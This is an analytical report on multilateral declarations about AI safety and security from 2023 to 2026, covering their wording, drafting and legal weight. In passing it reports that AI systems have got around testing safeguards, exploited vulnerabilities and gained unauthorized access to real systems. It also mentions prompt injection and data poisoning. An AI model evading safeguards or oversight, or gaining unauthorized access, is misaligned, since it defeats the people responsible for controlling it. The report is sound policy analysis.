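# Multilateral declarations on AI security and whether they can set common baseline commitments

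## What these declarations are and what they try to secure

A multilateral declaration is a text in which several governments set out shared principles or intentions without creating obligations under international law. Since late 2023, governments have signed a series of declarations on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), beginning at a summit at Bletchley Park in England on 1–2 November 2023 and continuing in Seoul on 21–22 May 2024 (CSIS, *France’s AI Action Summit*). Many of these texts concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

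On 9 November 2026, heads of government and company chiefs signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, with France as host. On 15 November, the United States and nine other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) lists the nine as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. All ten take part in Pax Silica, a US-led coalition launched in December 2025 that works on AI supply chains.

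The two texts have very little subject matter in common, although their titles suggest that both are about security. The Paris signatories worry about what a powerful model might do, or what someone might do with it, while those in San Francisco worry about who gets the technology and whether the ports, power supplies and networks behind it keep working.

### How a declaration differs from a treaty

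The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 defines a treaty, roughly, as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever the document is called. The states must have meant to bind themselves, and lawyers look for that intent in the wording and in the circumstances of the signing. Governments can misjudge whether a document is binding. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that meeting minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement, although Bahrain's minister protested that he had never meant to make one.

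Drafters who want to avoid that outcome choose their verbs with care. In the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty, each state "undertakes never under any circumstances" to make such weapons, and "shall" runs through the articles that follow. By contrast, in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), the founders affirm, recognize, believe, encourage, seek and intend, but never use "shall". They come closest to accepting a duty when they say they "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to technology. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) is more cautious still. In it, leaders "express our shared intent to take steps toward fostering" a common scientific understanding of AI safety, which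 falls well short of requiring governments to do anything.

The verbs in a declaration do not alone determine whether it is legally binding. The Paris signatories use "commit" repeatedly, but Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* describes the result as a non-binding communiqué. Such promises are political commitments. If a signatory breaks one, the others can complain, stop keeping their own side, or trust that government less next time, but they cannot sue.

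Treaties and declarations also differ in procedure. After signing a treaty, most governments seek approval at home and then formally confirm it, a step called ratification. An American president needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. United Nations members must also register their treaties with the UN, which publishes them. Some treaties send disputes to a court, although the International Court of Justice can hear a case only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. A declaration involves none of this, and whatever effect it has begins when governments sign it.

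A declaration does not even need one fixed text. Three governments put the Paris document online under different titles: *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, the French presidency, 2026), *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) and *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). The Canadian and Dutch versions also differ on an important point, since both list areas where signatories want quick results but only the Dutch list includes "verification". With a treaty, the depositary (the government or body that keeps the authentic text) would have had to resolve these differences.

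### Why governments choose the weaker form

The obvious reason to use a declaration rather than a treaty is speed. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, after many years of talks, and took effect in April 1997. Pax Silica produced its first declaration at its launch and its second eleven months later. Governments can also time a declaration to a diplomatic event, which they can almost never do with ratification. Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, a statement by about twenty national leaders, on 21 September 2026, two days before the UN Security Council met on AI. The San Francisco signing came four days before a planned meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping.

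Critics accept the point about speed but draw a different conclusion. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, warned in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on undisturbed. He wanted the European Union and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against computer attacks, rather than make more declarations, and to punish violations with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions.

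Governments can also sign a declaration without a parliamentary vote, which helps most in the United States, where 34 senators can block a treaty. Confidentiality is another advantage, because much of what governments might tell each other about AI security touches on intelligence or export controls, and signatories don't have to publish what their officials later agree in a working group.

Declarations also leave signatories room to change course. A state must give 90 days' notice and explain itself to leave the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it can leave a declaration without notice. The Japanese developer Sakana AI is among the ten company signatories on the Prime Minister of Canada's page of 9 November but not among the nine on the Dutch page a day later. Neither page includes an explanation, so the company may have withdrawn or an official may have left its name off by mistake. The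 loose form lets signatories disagree about basics too. Since September 2026 the US government has used the term "super intelligence" (SI) for what others call artificial intelligence, and a footnote in the San Francisco text allows that some participants use one term to mean the other.

The Paris Call illustrates another advantage of declarations, which is that companies can sign them. Normally, only states and international organizations become parties to treaties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris text alongside governments, and because developers rather than ministries hold the models, their signatures may matter more than those of one or two additional governments.

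Such declarations may achieve little without enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society, told Global News that he objected to nothing in the Paris statement, but that without regulators to follow up, "it will never work". The Call for Control has the same limitation. Its signatories want "mandatory" testing of models before release, but the document is not binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the call creates no UN agency or testing regime and leaves the technical thresholds for intervention to later negotiation.

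### Five things "AI security" can mean

People use "AI security" for at least five different jobs, and a government can take up any one of them while neglecting the rest.

Preventing theft is the most literal sense of AI security. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers produced by training. Whoever copies them can run the model without paying for the training, and can work on removing its safeguards in private. Training methods and other research secrets are worth stealing for similar reasons. The San Francisco signatories come close to addressing this kind of theft. In the State Department note that Tulsa Today reprinted, they define sensitive technologies partly as those "whose theft, illicit transfer, or acquisition by hostile actors" would give a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, and they include software and knowledge. Model weights surely fit that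 definition, though the text never mentions them. VOA described the passage as a commitment to work together against theft and smuggling, but the signatories affirm only that safeguarding these things is "a shared endeavor". The text doesn't cover testing models for dangerous abilities or keeping them under control.

A different aim is to protect chips, data centres and their supply chains against sabotage and against suppliers who use a strong position to put pressure on other countries. The Pax Silica Declaration is almost wholly about this. Its signatories list "frontier foundation models" alongside semiconductors, minerals refining, energy and transport, as one more layer of the technology. They state that trustworthy systems are essential to security, but otherwise don't address what those models might do in use.

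AI systems already in use need defending against attack. An attacker might hide instructions in a web page that a model will read, or slip corrupted examples into its training data. Such attacks were the main concern of the Guidelines for Secure AI System Development, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published with partner agencies in November 2023. The guidelines are technical advice from agencies rather than a declaration by leaders. They treat an AI system much as security engineers treat other software that may be attacked, and they include advice on protecting the model itself from theft. They include little about customers who ask a working model for help causing serious harm, which requires no break-in.

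Work on misuse deals with that customer. At Seoul, ministers recognized that a model could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons. They also addressed models that escape human oversight, and mentioned resistance to attack as one criterion for judging risk. Their statement does not treat the AI supply chain as a security problem, and it mentions chips only once, in a passage about using less electricity.

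Keeping control of the system itself is the strangest of the five to people from ordinary computer security, because the threat is the software they are running. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) is the clearest example. Its signatories report that capable AI systems have recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to real-world systems, and they insist that AI stay under human direction, oversight and control. The call does not address stolen weights, chips or supply chains.

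These aims can also conflict. Both the Call for Control and the Paris Call favour independent testing, which means giving outsiders enough access to examine a model properly, and each extra person with deep access could be a route for theft. The conflict is sharper for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Theft of the weights is then no longer a concern, but anyone can try to remove the safeguards against misuse. The Paris signatories acknowledge that risk and, in the same sentence, say they want to preserve the benefits of open-weight development, which suggests that theft was probably not their first concern.

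### The main texts

Most of these lists stay open after the signing ceremony, so a count means little without its date.

| Text | Date | Signatories, with date of count | Who published the list | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU (November 2023) | British government | Misuse; loss of control |
| Guidelines for Secure AI System Development | November 2023 | Agencies from 18 countries (November 2023) | National Cyber Security Centre | Attacks on systems in use; theft of models; supply chain in part |
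| Seoul Declaration and Ministerial Statement | 21 and 22 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU for the declaration; 27 and the EU for the statement (May 2024) | Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Misuse; loss of control; attacks in passing |
| Pax Silica Declaration | 12 December 2025 | 7 countries (12 December 2025) | Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Chips, data centres and supply chains |
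| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and one UN agency (2026) | Indian Ministry of External Affairs | Security of AI systems, in one general passage |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September 2026 | 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission (21 September 2026) | President of the Republic of Finland | Loss of control; other risks only in general terms |
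| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | 9 November 2026 | 9 governments and 9 companies (10 November 2026) | Government of the Netherlands | Misuse; loss of control |
| San Francisco Declaration | 15 November 2026 | 10 countries (15 November 2026) | US State Department | Supply chains and infrastructure; theft of technology in general terms |

Some of these signatory counts changed within a day. The Canadian page for the Paris Call listed six governments on the day of signing, and by the next morning the Dutch page had added Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries behind the Call for Control one day after the Finnish page showed 20. Pax Silica grew more slowly but by much more. In June, the European Commission announced in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) that it had signed for the whole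 EU, and ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, put the total at 25 signatories by August. A separate Pax Silica text, the AI Opportunity Statement, had 35. Anyone citing the number of Pax Silica signatories therefore has to specify both the document and the month.

The New Delhi declaration has by far the longest list of endorsers, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran (Indian Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). These countries agree on very little, and they were able to endorse the same text because its wording is weak. "Voluntary" occurs ten times in a short text, and on security the endorsers only recognize that it is important. A longer list does not always mean weaker wording, as Seoul showed on a smaller scale. The 27 countries in the ministers' statement there accepted more specific language about weapons and loss of control than the ten in the leaders' declaration of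 the day before.

None of the declarations in the table from Seoul onwards names model weights as something to protect. The Seoul leaders came no closer than mentioning "appropriate research security practices", and the Paris Call uses the word "weight" only in "open-weight". Anyone who wants a common minimum for guarding frontier models against theft would have to read it into the general language of San Francisco or go to the security agencies' technical guidance.

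The three texts of autumn 2026 also have different signatories, and no government appears on all three of the official lists in the table. Japan and Britain signed in both Paris and San Francisco, while Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates joined the Call for Control and the San Francisco Declaration. Jacob Helberg, the US under-secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the San Francisco text a week after the others, according to a Financial Times report cited in News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). If the Netherlands signed, it would be on all three lists.

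## How a declaration is drafted and signed

Governments usually publish a declaration after signing it but keep the drafts private. Outsiders have to reconstruct the bargaining from leaks and small differences between published copies. Both Pax Silica declarations left some evidence of this kind.

### The founding declaration

The United States began by signing a short text with one ally, Japan, on 11 December 2025, the day before the founding summit in Washington. In the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2025), the two governments recalled their recent memorandums on critical minerals, shipbuilding and science, and Japan wrote that it "welcomes and supports" the new initiative and its declaration. Neither side promised anything specific, but Japan had now endorsed the declaration before any government had signed it. The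 two governments gave no reason for wanting a separate text, though a host probably finds it easier to collect signatures once a large country has gone first.

The signing took place at the start of the summit on 12 December, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the “Pax Silica Summit”* (2025). The negotiators must therefore have settled the wording beforehand, and the discussion that followed could not change it. The participants were of fairly modest rank. Japan sent a senior deputy minister, Takeshi Akahori, and the US under-secretary Jacob Helberg chaired the summit, whereas heads of government signed the Paris Call eleven months later.

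Seven countries signed the declaration: the United States, Japan, Australia, Israel, South Korea, Singapore and Britain. Asia Times reported that the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates took part in the summit without signing, and that Taiwan attended as a special guest. Press accounts can mistakenly count participants as signatories. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* names the Netherlands and the Emirates as signatories, although neither is on the Japanese or the Australian list.

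NE Global's article is useful because it includes what the outlet presented as the complete declaration. The wording of that text differs from the copies that governments later published.

| Version printed by NE Global | Copy published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
|---|---|
| A paragraph recalling President Trump's call for a new economic diplomacy | No such paragraph |
| "reducing coercive dependencies" | "reducing excessive dependencies" |
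| "state-backed overcapacity" | "overcapacity" |
| "coordinating the enforcement of our respective policies" | "cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies" |
| Control "by countries or entities of concern" | Control, with no mention of by whom |
| Non-market practices "of third countries" | Non-market practices, with no mention of whose |
| "deploy only trusted information networks" | "deploy trusted information networks" |

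NE Global's version is probably an earlier American draft. It contains a garbled phrase about networks free from control of "countries with countries or entities of concern", which someone would surely have corrected before the signing. It also uses the phrase "coercive dependencies", which is not in the signed text but which the State Department used when it launched the initiative, according to VOA. If NE Global's version did come first, the negotiators removed the phrases that pointed most directly at an adversary, along with the tribute to Trump. No public record shows which government asked for which cut. Readers of the signed text can still guess that China is the main concern, but any signatory can tell Beijing that the declaration isn't about China.

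Even the official copies differ slightly, though the difference hardly matters in practice. The governments intend to work on "enhancing investment security" in the Japanese copy and on "cooperating on investment security" in the copy from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The Australian phrase also appears in NE Global's version, so the department may have posted a slightly earlier draft.

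Governments that join later cannot reopen the wording. The copy of the *Pax Silica Declaration* on the Lithuanian government's website has the same text as Japan's. This let the group grow quickly without another round of negotiation, but a latecomer can only accept or decline what the founders wrote.

Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the declaration as a non-binding statement of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policy and is best read as a signal to the rest of the world. If that signal is most of what a government gets by signing, the diplomats had good reason to take trouble over the wording, including the choice between "overcapacity" and "state-backed overcapacity".

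### The American draft for San Francisco

In November 2026 the United States had a second declaration ready, which it wanted its partners to endorse at a ceremony in San Francisco on 15 November. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) described the aim as turning Pax Silica, the supply-chain alliance, into a wider economic security pact. Governments already in Pax Silica would not have to sign the new declaration, because it was separate from the founding one.

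The draft is not public. European ambassadors discussed it, Euronews saw it, and the Italian news site Key4biz summarized what Euronews had seen. The American drafters wanted partners to agree that economic security is fundamental to national security. They proposed a "common understanding" on protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure by diversifying supply chains and coordinating responses to economic coercion.

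Several European governments objected that "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure" were too vague, and asked for objective criteria to decide what the declaration covered. They worried that Washington would otherwise have wide latitude to introduce restrictions and then ask its allies to follow. They had in mind the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration introduced in 2025 and the Trump administration withdrew before it took effect. It would have limited access to the most advanced AI chips in a number of countries, including some EU members. Such a rule is especially awkward for the EU because goods are supposed to move freely within its single market, so a chip sold lawfully in one member state could be moved to another.

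They also disliked the term "super intelligence". Trump favours it, but the AI Act, the EU's main law on the subject, defines artificial intelligence and not super intelligence. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a note saying that, in the EU context, the term should be read as artificial intelligence. Many researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. On that reading, the governments would be agreeing to protect a much narrower set of supply chains than the drafters presumably meant. Officials who later have to turn the declaration into rules would need to know which meaning was intended.

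The remaining objection was to a US proposal for a working group to explore regulatory approaches more favourable to innovation. The EU feared that other countries would use the group to press it to change its own rules, including the AI Act. This objection had little to do with security, so a government could accept all the text on protecting technology and still hesitate to join the group.

On Wednesday 11 November, EU governments gave the Commission a mandate to represent the Union and negotiate the content with the Americans. That left four days before the ceremony, and the mandate did not include permission to sign. Key4biz reported at the time that nobody could be sure the permission would arrive by then.

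### What changed before the signing

It did not arrive in time. Ten governments signed on 15 November, and the Commission was not among them.

The final text, as reprinted by Tulsa Today, includes a footnote on terminology: "For some participants, 'super intelligence' refers to 'artificial intelligence.'" The footnote is close to what the Commission had requested, and that request most likely explains it, although Britain, Japan or another signatory may have wanted the same clarification for its own reasons. The Commission wanted to name the EU and state how the term should be understood there. The footnote is weaker because it names no one, so a reader cannot tell which of the ten governments take "super intelligence" to mean AI, or what the others take it to mean. The general wording also has a practical advantage for the EU, because the Commission could sign later and rely on the footnote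 without asking anyone to amend it.

Very little else can be traced. The final text describes each of the two protected categories in a paragraph, which might be a response to the complaint about vagueness. But those paragraphs could equally have been in the draft already, and the Europeans could have found them too loose. Key4biz's summary is not detailed enough to show which happened. Either way, the Europeans did not get objective criteria, since the signatories provide no list of technologies or technical thresholds.

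The working group on regulation remains among the five that the State Department proposes, listed first as "pro-innovation policy frameworks". The list appears in the department's introductory note. In the declaration itself, the ten governments resolve only to "establish working groups among us", without naming subjects. Negotiators may have moved the list out of the declaration to make it easier for reluctant governments to sign, or it may never have been there.

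The closing passage seems to have changed little from the draft. Key4biz quoted the draft as ending with the idea that the vigilance of all strengthens the security of each signatory, and reported that this notion of collective vigilance, with no clear limits, was adding to the European doubts. The ten governments affirmed nearly the same sentence, with "participant" where the Italian has "signatory", which could be a real edit or just an effect of translation.

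The signatories repeated the phrase "our respective policies" from the founding declaration of 2025, so it should not be counted as a concession either. The phrase does suggest that each government keeps its own export controls and investment rules, which is what the Europeans wanted to hear.

On 16 November Key4biz, citing the newspaper La Repubblica, predicted that the Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands would sign within days. Helberg had expected the same. By early December there was no public report that any of the four had signed or refused.

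### What the ten governments agreed to

The San Francisco Declaration is about a page and a half long. Most of it is a preamble of nine clauses, which begin with words such as "Recognizing", "Convinced" and "Mindful". The signatories then "declare our common understanding" that protecting two categories of things is essential to economic security.

The first category, sensitive technologies, covers software, knowledge, goods, materials, components and means of production that are essential to SI supply chains and meet one of two tests. The first test concerns theft or "acquisition by hostile actors", and a technology also meets it if it gives those actors undue economic leverage over the participants. A technology meets the second test if its unauthorized transfer or misuse could pose significant risks to the participants' economic and national security.

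Both tests are broad. "Acquisition" covers more than theft, since a hostile actor could also buy a technology openly or take over the company that makes it. Economic leverage is enough on its own, so a refining process for an obscure mineral could qualify even with no military use. The other test is looser still, because it requires only that misuse of the technology "could" cause significant risk. Most advanced chips, most frontier models and much ordinary industrial equipment would probably pass.

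The governments do not define a hostile actor. It might be a state, a company that answers to a state, or a criminal group, and each signatory can decide for itself. The governments also name no country except themselves. The ten signatories have different adversaries and trading partners, and this wording spared them from having to draw up a common list of hostile states, which Israel, Qatar and India would have had trouble agreeing on.

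The other category, critical infrastructure, means the physical and digital systems that underpin SI supply chains and would cause significant harm if they were disrupted, came under hostile control, or had their data exposed. Most of the examples concern moving goods: ports, terminals, transport and logistics networks, the energy and communications systems they depend on, and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The signatories do not mention data centres here, although they did in the founding declaration. Data centres must fall under the general description, since it would be strange to protect the port that receives the chips but not the building that runs them. Still, readers will find more about cranes and shipping data than about standards for guarding a frontier developer's computers.

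The signatories set no deadlines, adopt no measures and do not agree to report to one another. Key4biz added that they had assigned no funds, started no new plants and divided up no production capacity. They decide on only one future step, establishing the working groups, and they put that decision in the preamble, where diplomats normally state motives rather than commitments.

The State Department wrote in its introductory note that the coalition now has "a common baseline and a path to act on it" and that the participants are "committing" to protect these technologies together. This is stronger than the language of the declaration itself, in which the ten governments never use the word "commit". They agreed on a rough description of what needs protecting, but not on a baseline, if that means a minimum set of security measures that every participant is expected to meet. A baseline would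 require such a description, but nearly all of the work of setting one remains.

### Approval at home

How quickly a government can sign a declaration depends a good deal on its domestic rules, even when the text is not binding. The EU and the United States are nearly opposites in this respect.

In the EU, the Commission needs approval from the Council, where ministers of the member states sit, before it signs even a non-binding international agreement. The Court of Justice settled this in July 2016 in Case C-660/13. The Commission had signed an addendum to a memorandum of understanding with Switzerland, concerning a Swiss financial contribution after Croatia joined the Union, without the Council's approval. It argued that its role of representing the EU abroad was enough for a text that created no legal obligations. The Court annulled the decision to sign. It held that deciding to sign a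 non-binding agreement is a way of making policy, which the EU treaties assign to the Council. The Commission needs this approval even if it has stayed within a negotiating position that the Council already approved, because the Council must also be able to judge the result.

To apply the ruling, the institutions' secretaries-general agreed on arrangements for non-binding instruments in 2017. The Council files these papers under the abbreviation NBI. The Commission first informs the Council that it intends to open discussions, as with the Council of the EU's *Dushanbe Declaration* (2026), an environmental text. Later it requests authorization to sign, as in the Council of the EU's *Friends of the Cali Fund Statement* (2026), which concerns biodiversity. The last stage can go quickly if nobody objects. The Council of the EU's *List of 'A' Items* (2025), which covers items that ministers adopt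 without debate, includes a research declaration with Latin American and Caribbean states. The member states' ambassadors had approved it on 24 September 2025, and ministers met on 29 and 30 September.

The EU's accession to the founding Pax Silica declaration shows how long the process can take. By March 2026, the Council had the Commission's notice that it intended to talk to the State Department, labelled "1st step" in a list kept by the Austrian Parliament (2026). Some governments wanted assurances first. France asked the Commission to clarify how the Council would steer EU participation, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*. After the Commission gave guarantees, the ambassadors approved the authorization without discussion on 3 June, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US ‘Pax silica’ initiative* (2026), and the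 Council was due to adopt it formally on 8 June. A senior official flew to the United States to sign in late June. In Adnkronos' *EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today’* (2026), a Commission spokesman called the Council's mandate "crucial".

The Commission needed about three months to join a declaration whose wording was already final, but in November it had four days to negotiate a new one and then seek permission to sign it. The Europeans might well have stayed away from San Francisco anyway, given their objections, but the Commission would have struggled to meet the deadline even if it had liked the draft.

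The US executive branch regards signing non-binding texts as part of the president's constitutional power to conduct foreign relations, so it does not seek anyone's approval. Congress receives a report afterwards under the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972, which at first covered only binding agreements. Congress extended the Act in 2022 to "qualifying non-binding instruments" because, as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee complained, such texts had multiplied and lawmakers could see less of what the government was promising abroad.

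The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) explains how the rule works. An instrument qualifies if the United States concludes it with a foreign government or other foreign body and it could reasonably be expected to significantly affect US foreign policy. The State Department considers factors including how important the text is to relations with another country, whether it brings a new commitment or risk for the whole nation, and whether Congress or the public is interested. A text that fails this test still qualifies if the chair or the senior opposition member of either foreign affairs committee requests it in writing. The senior Democrat on the Senate committee did this in April 2025 to obtain the arrangements with El Salvador for detaining people removed from the United States, and the Department supplied the diplomatic notes the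 next month.

Each month the Secretary of State must send Congress the texts finalized in the previous month and explain the legal authority for them. The State Department must publish that information within 120 days after an instrument becomes operative. If the San Francisco Declaration qualifies, Congress should receive it in December 2026 and the Department should publish the entry by about mid-March 2027.

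It is uncertain whether the US State Department will treat such a declaration as a qualifying instrument under 1 USC 112b. The Department's *Information described in 1 USC 112b(a)(1)(A)(iii) and (B)(iii)* (2026) lists the twelve instruments it reported on 30 January 2026, nearly all of which date from December 2025. They include five health agreements with African countries and a joint fact sheet from a ministerial meeting with Australia. The Pax Silica Declaration and the statement with Japan are not on the list. The Department may have reported them in a different month. It may also have decided that the founding text of a coalition it was promoting would have no significant impact on foreign policy, but that would be hard to reconcile with listing a fact sheet.

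The omission does little harm when the government has published the declaration. The reporting duty would matter more for whatever the working groups produce, since those texts may never be public. But the law exempts non-binding instruments concluded under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or any part of the intelligence community. Arrangements for protecting frontier models against foreign spies could easily fall under that exemption, in which case Congress would have no right under this law to see them.

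These differences favour whoever drafts the text. A US administration can write, revise and sign a declaration within a week. The EU's member governments get a real say before the Commission signs, but on someone else's schedule.

### Drafting devices and their costs

The drafters used a few techniques to get ten governments with different laws, industries and rivals to agree on one text in San Francisco. Each technique removes a disagreement from the text, but the disagreement usually comes back later.

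Agreement depends mostly on vague nouns. Australia, which mines critical minerals, and Singapore, which runs one of the world's busiest ports, can both endorse the protection of "sensitive technologies" because each can read its own concerns into the term. But nobody can say afterwards that a signatory has failed to protect these technologies. Broad terms also tend to favour the strongest member of a group, which can act first and present its own reading as the shared one. Europeans made this complaint about the draft, and Key4biz repeated it after the ceremony. If operating rules come later, European governments could end up coordinating controls and restrictions with no matching guarantee of access to technology or investment.

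A precise list of technologies would go out of date within months and would reveal to adversaries what the signatories consider most valuable. Export-control lists have the same problem, which governments manage by updating them. The signatories could have set up a similar way to update a list, but they did not.

A footnote is easier to agree on than a shared definition, because it lets a government keep its own vocabulary while everyone signs the same sentence. The San Francisco declaration has a one-line footnote of this kind. Its signatories wrote in the preamble that their work "must be anchored in a shared understanding of foundational concepts", but they left the central concept undefined. If the working groups ever write a security standard for "SI systems", they will have to decide whether the term includes an ordinary chatbot, because the footnote doesn't specify this.

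Qualifying phrases such as "as appropriate" let each government decide whether to act. In the founding declaration, the signatories intend to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against non-market practices. A government that takes no action can say that none was appropriate and still have complied with the declaration. The San Francisco Declaration does not use the phrase, probably because it contains no actions that would need qualifying.

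Finally, drafters can leave difficult questions to a working group. The five groups proposed in San Francisco would cover regulation that favours innovation, the adoption of SI in key sectors, supply-chain cooperation, "safe harbors and supply chain security hubs", and the security and resilience of SI itself. The State Department did not explain in its note whether "safe harbor" means a protected port or, in the legal sense, protection from liability.

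It is hard to judge so far whether the groups will do more than meet. The Emirati state news agency, WAM (2026), reported that participants discussed what the groups could deliver over the next six months, or by about May 2027. The group on security and resilience seems most likely to produce anything on guarding frontier models. At the retreat, the Emirati delegate, Omran Sharaf, also took part in a discussion with the president of the security company CrowdStrike on "end-to-end security for superintelligence models". That subject is more specific than anything the ten governments signed, but this was a conversation with a company, not an agenda for the group.

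Because the question was deferred, the signatories have agreed to a process without knowing what it will require of them, and officials can settle the details in meetings that neither legislators nor the press attend. Governments that did not sign on 15 November risk joining after terms have been settled. If the groups start work before the Commission has its authorization, others could decide what "sensitive technologies" means in practice before the EU joins.

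## What leaders' declarations on frontier AI ask of states and developers

The ten governments in San Francisco agreed on which supply chains matter but barely addressed the models themselves. Heads of government have dealt with the models in a separate series of declarations that began at Bletchley Park in 2023. At first, the signatories did little more than agree that frontier AI could be dangerous. By autumn 2026, they wanted developers to test models before release and to be able to switch them off.

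### Bletchley and Seoul

At Bletchley, governments recognized that the most capable models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm, whether or not anyone intended it. They gave developers a particularly strong responsibility for safety testing but set no deadlines. The United States and China both signed, so later negotiators at least had a description of the problem that the two main AI powers had accepted.

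Six months later in Seoul, ten national leaders and the EU backed the new AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, and wanted to link them in an international network. That network now operates as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and the Paris signatories rely on it.

The ministers who met the next day were more ambitious. They accepted that governments have a role in promoting outside evaluation of dangerous models developed on their territory. They also wanted to identify thresholds at which risks would be severe unless reduced, and the model abilities that could lead to those risks. Without such thresholds, a promise to act on dangerous models is hard to apply. According to the copy kept by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the ministers "plan to collaborate" on this with companies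 and researchers, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. That summit ended in February 2025 without agreed thresholds, and there were still none when leaders signed declarations in late 2026.

Developers made their promises in Seoul in a separate document, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the leaders only "note" in their declaration. Governments and companies made no promises to each other in either document.

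### Why almost anyone could endorse New Delhi

By the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, the agenda had widened from dangerous models to jobs, science, energy and access to computing. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, lists 86 countries and two international organizations as backing the declaration on 21 February, including the United States and China. The Indian Ministry of External Affairs' list has since grown to 90 countries. The United States had not signed the previous year's summit statement.

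A country could endorse every paragraph of the New Delhi declaration without taking on any new work, mostly because of the verbs it uses. The summit organizers had prepared a charter, two "commons", a network of science institutions, two sets of guiding principles and two playbooks, among other things. Endorsers "take note" of most of these and "recognize" the rest, but adopt none of them. In diplomatic usage, a government that takes note of a document accepts that it exists and gives no opinion on it.

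The declaration's subject matter also helped it attract endorsements. It does not use the words "risk", "safety" or "frontier", and its endorsers ask nothing of developers. American officials could like the references to "industry-led voluntary measures" and to policies that enable innovation. China and many poorer countries could like the passages on national sovereignty and affordable access to AI. This is a guess about motives, since few governments explain why they endorse a summit text, but each of those phrases removes a reason not to endorse it.

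AFP reported that analysts had expected a vague outcome, given the summit's broad focus and the vague promises made at the three previous summits. One item in the declaration, the Trusted AI Commons, might matter for security. The endorsers describe it as a shared platform for technical tools, benchmarks and good practice, which could be useful to a government with few specialists of its own, but nobody promised to supply the content.

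### The Call for Control

Seven months later, Finland and Norway put forward a declaration with far fewer signatories and a much sharper text. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told the Norwegian outlet VG that the initiative responded to concerns that people at AI companies had themselves expressed, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Most of the 22 signatories listed by the President of the Republic of Finland were heads of state or government, but Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed through their foreign ministers.

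The leaders at Seoul ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including tests before release and independent evaluation by people with "sufficient access". Access matters because an evaluator who can only send questions to a finished model, as a customer would, may never find out what the model can do once someone has removed its safeguards.

The signatories call the testing "mandatory", but they address that demand to companies. Only a government can require a company to test its models, and none of the signatories promises to pass a law that does so. The gap between the demand and existing law is small for the eight EU members that signed, because the AI Act already requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. It is probably much wider for Australia or Kenya.

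The leaders ask governments and regional organizations for common standards, shared reports of serious safety incidents, and access to expertise and trusted evaluation for countries in every region. The twenty signatory governments could have started some of this themselves, such as exchanging incident reports, but the call contains no arrangement for exchanging them.

Finally, they ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites under binding agreements with individual states and has physical material to measure. Governments have not agreed what an AI inspector would measure or where to set the thresholds. Hindustan Times reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres,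 nonetheless welcomed the idea in almost the same words.

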